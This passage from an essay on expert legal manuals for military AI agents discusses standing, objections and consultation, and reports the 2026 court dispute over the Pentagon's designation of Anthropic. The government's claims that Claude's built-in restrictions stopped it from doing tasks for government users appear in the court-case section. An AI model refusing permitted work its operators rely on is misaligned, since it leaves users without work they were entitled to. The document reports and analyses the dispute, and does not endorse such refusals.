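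A manual that restates existing law cannot ban a type of weapon that states have not banned. If its experts read an unclear rule in a way that favours armed forces, later negotiators might have to start from that reading.

The Geneva conference gives some reason to doubt that manuals are the main obstacle to a treaty. The talks stalled although no manual on military AI had been published, and delegates said quietly that Russia's head of delegation had no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. A government with that position would not need a manual as an excuse to refuse a treaty. But a manual could influence undecided governments, especially if the Lieber Manual comes out while the Geneva expert group is considering whether its own text should bind states.

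The Lieber Manual can reduce the risk by listing the questions on which its drafters found no law, and by stating in its introduction that the absence of a rule is not an argument against creating one. Governments that want a treaty could then cite the manual as evidence that they need one.

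## Who may contest the rules, and by what means

People will dispute some rules even in a manual that lists its own gaps. A navy may find a rule too strict, and a company that builds agents may know that none of its products could follow it. How much their objections count depends on their standing, a term this section uses in two senses.

### Standing in court and in the argument

Standing is the right to bring a claim in court. Only states can bring cases at the International Court of Justice, and a state must normally claim that another state broke an obligation owed to it. The court applies a looser rule to some treaties. In 2022 it allowed The Gambia to sue Myanmar over its treatment of the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, because every party to the Genocide Convention has an interest in the others' compliance.

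Nobody has standing to challenge a private manual in court, because it does not decide anyone's rights and so gives a court no decision to overturn. Nor can a state sue the experts who wrote it for misstating the law. Judges will consider a rule from a manual only if somebody cites it in a dispute about something else, such as an erased server. The parties can then argue that the rule is wrong, but others usually cannot.

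Standing can also mean being recognised as a participant in the debate over a rule's content. Someone has this standing if the drafters feel obliged to consider their objection and readers would trust the manual less if the drafters ignored it. This matters because few disputes about cyber operations reach an international court, so for most rules the drafting sessions are the closest equivalent to a court hearing.

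The drafters can hear everyone's objections without giving them equal weight. A state's objection is evidence about the law because states make customary international law. Engineers can offer evidence about what an agent can do, which may show that a rule is unworkable but not that states have rejected it.

### Protest, publication and silence

A state that objects to a rule of customary law needs to do so publicly while the rule is still forming. A state that persistently objects during that period is not bound by the rule, and if enough states object, the rule will not form. Once the rule is established, a new objection does not release a state from it. In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, Britain argued against Norway that a general rule limited the length of the line a country could draw across the mouth of a bay to claim the water behind it. The International Court of Justice found no such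 general rule, and added that the rule would not have applied to Norway in any case because Norway had always opposed it.

A private comment to a manual's editors may improve the text but does not protect the state in this way, because other governments don't know about it. A state could instead publish a position that accepts or rejects particular rules by number. Even two pages from a small foreign ministry on the three rules that matter most to it would be much better than nothing.

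Most states will probably say nothing. Silence sometimes counts as acceptance, as it did in Thailand's dispute with Cambodia over the temple of Preah Vihear. In 1908 France, which then controlled Cambodia, sent the Thai government a map that put the temple on the Cambodian side of the border. Thai officials asked for more copies and did not object for decades. In 1962 the International Court of Justice held that Thailand had accepted the map.

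That map came from another government and concerned Thailand's own territory, so it plainly called for a response. A manual makes no claim on any particular state, and many governments have no lawyer free to read several hundred pages of commentary. Under the International Law Commission's test, their silence should therefore not count as agreement with a private text.

States have more reason to contest a manual's rule once a government acts on it. If State A sends an agent into foreign networks and publicly cites a manual to justify this, other states face a legal claim by a government, and those whose networks are at risk have good reason to answer it. If they stay silent for years, a court might eventually treat their silence as acceptance of State A's conduct, though not of the manual.

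### Experts, companies and the Red Cross

An expert who disagrees with the group can ask for the commentary to include the minority view. This is more useful than resigning, because a government or judge can later rely on the minority's reasons. International judges have long published signed dissents, and lawyers sometimes come to prefer a dissent to the majority's view.

Companies that build agents have a good claim to be heard because they know how their systems fail. They also have money at stake. A company that sells to armed forces may want loose rules, while one with costly safeguards may want rules that impose the same costs on its rivals. The drafters can deal with these conflicts of interest by asking companies for data. If a company says that no agent can reliably tell a clinic's server from a supply depot's, it should provide the test results and the error rate.

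The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has a stronger claim in the law of armed conflict. States helped to adopt the statutes that task it with promoting understanding of that law and preparing its development. But its aim is to protect people in war, so it may conclude that a rule exists before states have accepted it. The United States made this criticism, among others, of the ICRC's study of customary law.

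Campaign groups have no such mandate, but they can collect evidence of harm that governments would rather not publish. When the International Court of Justice gives advisory opinions to United Nations bodies, it keeps unsolicited statements from non-governmental organisations out of the case file but makes them available for states to consult and cite. A manual group could usefully do the same with unsolicited submissions.

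### States that import AI

A state that buys its AI abroad has the same legal standing as one that builds it, but much less practical influence. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) gives an example of this dependence on foreign suppliers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend two models, and developers in India lost access to them overnight.

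Importing states can argue that they are "specially affected". Lawyers give particular attention to such states when identifying customary law. The United States used this idea against the ICRC's study on behalf of experienced military powers, but a country whose hospitals and ports are exposed to foreign agents is also specially affected. The Commission's commentary on custom supports this reading, since it warns against treating the term as a measure of a state's power.

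Manual groups should therefore look for the practice of states affected by other countries' agents, including their protests, police investigations and requests for help. If the drafters study only countries that operate agents, they will learn what those countries want to do but much less about what other states accept.

### People harmed by an agent

In the hospital case, where an agent changed patients' medicine doses, a patient might sue the laboratory under national law. If a foreign army ran the agent, the court would probably dismiss the suit without considering what the agent did, because states generally have immunity from each other's courts. In 2012 the International Court of Justice held that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. The patient's government could bring a claim against the other state, but it would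 have no duty to do so.

Patients could contribute more to a manual than to most court cases. The rules on proportionality and precautions depend partly on what harm an attacker should expect, and patients and hospital staff know what happens when records are wrong for six hours. For example, a nurse who has tried switching to paper could tell drafters which treatments would stop, which they might miss if they assumed that a hospital can switch easily.

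### Should anyone consult the AI systems?

Nobody appears to have proposed giving AI systems a say in a manual on warfare. In a comparable step, Anthropic has asked its Claude models for feedback on the constitution it uses to train them. One reason for doing this is that such systems may have interests of their own, though this remains very uncertain.

A simpler, practical reason to consult AI models is that they could help drafters find unclear wording. Drafters could give the same rule to several models and compare their interpretations. If one model interprets the rule as permitting it to wipe a shared server and another interprets it as forbidding this, the wording probably needs work. Using this test would not oblige the drafters to accept a model's opinion of what the law should be.

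### Anthropic's refusal

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, contested the rules for its system's use in war by refusing to sign a contract. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By January 2026 Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use it for work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

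In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. He said that if it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions.

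Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two laws. The company challenged the designations in two courts.

Anthropic defended the restrictions mainly on grounds of reliability. It did not think Claude could conduct lethal autonomous warfare safely, given how serious a mistake would be. It also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. Amodei accepted that the military makes military decisions, and offered to help it move to another supplier. In court, the company argued that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety and had given it no hearing beforehand. Bloomberg's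 *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer argued the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs.

The government's main argument was about who decides. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's risk assessment, warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. He also said that Anthropic's leaders had told the Pentagon at a meeting in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a restriction. If that is right, the objection is easy to understand, because an officer under attack cannot wait for a supplier's approval.

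### Two courts disagree

On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found it undisputed that the company cannot access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model, so its remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic. Lin thought the government's own conduct contradicted this. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract, saying, "I think we are very close here."

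Lin held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. She also found that the company was not a supply chain risk as defined in the law before her, which concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), she blocked the government-wide ban and the order to contractors as well. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

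The other case, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On 25 September, two of the three judges upheld the designation under the second law, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product "or otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users.

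The two courts described some of the same events differently. The majority in Washington said a dispute over Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure whether the model would work when needed. According to Lin, an Anthropic executive had questioned that use in a remark to a software vendor, but the company did nothing to stop it. Lin also said Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection. The government had also cited refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

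They also disagreed about motive. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the majority's reasoning, which relies on timing. Anthropic had argued for limits on AI since its founding, yet the Pentagon awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025 and acted against it only when negotiations failed. The majority concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused the contract term, not because of its advocacy. It also held that prompt notice and a later chance to respond provided a fair process.

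Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law did not authorise the designation. Constantin reports that she read the law as covering people who might sabotage or similarly manipulate a product, and found that its history concerned hostile states, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to other threats. The trade association CCIA objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling leaves contractors less certain of what counts as a risk.

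Lin's finding that Anthropic cannot access a deployed model answers the fear of sabotage during an operation well. It does not fully answer the majority's worry, since a model trained to refuse a task may do so without anyone at the company intervening. But the Pentagon tests each model before using it and could look for such refusals then. The designation therefore seems a drastic remedy for a problem that testing, or a different supplier, might have solved.

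### After the rulings

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not decided on the petition by 20 November. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported in August that the government was likely to appeal Lin's ruling.

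The Pentagon has been moving its classified AI work away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts, and its chief technology officer said in September that it had moved about 90 per cent. A presidential memo in June had already required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on.

Anthropic could sue because the designations harmed its business. Its claims relied on American procurement law and the US Constitution, so neither court had to decide whether international law allows an army to use Claude in autonomous weapons. A European company might not have the same options. Constantin notes that the EU's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military purposes, so a company that refused a military use would have to rely on its contract.

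The dispute still matters for expert manuals because once a supplier accepts "all lawful uses", the law is the main remaining limit on what the military may do with its model, and the military's own lawyers will usually decide what the law allows. A respected manual could give the supplier an independent text to cite when it disagrees with those lawyers. However, a company that has watched Anthropic lose its military work may be reluctant to criticise a draft manual in public, especially one from a military academy.

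People without a claim of their own could also take part in the Washington case. The court accepted briefs from amici curiae, or friends of the court, who may present arguments but do not become parties. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists briefs from retired military officers, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. The court refused a one-page brief from a private individual. A group writing a manual could similarly let outsiders present arguments without giving them a vote.

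### A procedure for objections

A manual's drafters could publish the draft, answer objections with reasons, record any dissent that remains, and set a date for revision.

| Step | Existing precedent | What would be new for a manual |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the draft | The International Law Commission publishes its drafts and gives governments time to comment | Opening every draft rule and its evidence to companies, charities and individuals |
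| Answer objections | US agencies must respond to significant public comments when they make regulations this way | A public list of objections with the drafters' replies |
| Record dissent | Tallinn experts dissented anonymously, and international judges sign their dissents | Letting each expert choose whether to sign |
| Set a date for revision | The UN's Global Mechanism on information security holds a review conference every five years | Fixing the date in the first edition |

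States saw drafts of *Tallinn Manual 2.0* in the Hague Process, and the third Tallinn project invited anyone to comment on the existing rules. But no major manual appears to have published its full draft and then answered the objections in public.

The drafters should sort objections by their grounds. An objector may offer evidence that states behave differently, identify a flaw in the legal reasoning, or complain that a rule is inconvenient. Only the first two are reasons to change a restatement. The drafters could record the third kind in an appendix for governments considering a treaty.

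Suppose a draft rule requires an officer to approve every step an agent takes on a foreign network. A defence ministry objects that this would make its agents too slow, which is an argument about policy. It then adds that five states publicly instruct their forces differently and say the law allows this. The drafters would have to answer the second point by changing the rule, explaining why the evidence is not enough, or moving the rule to a section of recommendations.

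The first edition should also say that silence during the comment period does not mean agreement. Otherwise the procedure could harm the states it is meant to help, because a government that missed the deadline might later be told that it had its chance to object. Two years would be a sensible interval before the first revision of a manual on AI agents. A new treaty, or public rejection of a rule by several states, could bring the date forward.

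### The cost in speed and candour

Suppose a manual has 100 rules and receives 30 comments on each. Many of the 3,000 comments will repeat each other, and anyone can now use AI to produce hundreds more, so the drafters should reply to each distinct argument instead of each comment. If there are 600 arguments and each takes an hour, two lawyers could answer them in about eight weeks. With a six-month comment period, the procedure would add roughly eight months, which is a lot for a small, quick group like Newport's but much less of a burden for a project as long as San Remo's. These figures are invented, but a convener could make a similar estimate before raising money.

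Candour is harder to protect. Government lawyers may speak freely in a closed meeting because nobody will quote them, and a company with defence contracts has obvious reasons to be cautious. The drafters could accept confidential comments and publish the arguments without names. But they should not count confidential statements as evidence of customary international law, because a practice can help make law only if other states are able to know about it.

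Public comment periods also favour organisations with staff to write submissions. A large defence ministry could send 80 pages, while a small state or a hospital association might send none. The convener could spend part of the budget on translation, short summaries and online meetings for states that would otherwise not comment. This would probably improve the manual's reception more than a longer comment period would.

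A group that cannot carry out the whole procedure should at least publish its replies to states and let its experts record their dissent. States would then know whether the group had considered their evidence, and lawyers could see which rules the experts disagreed on.
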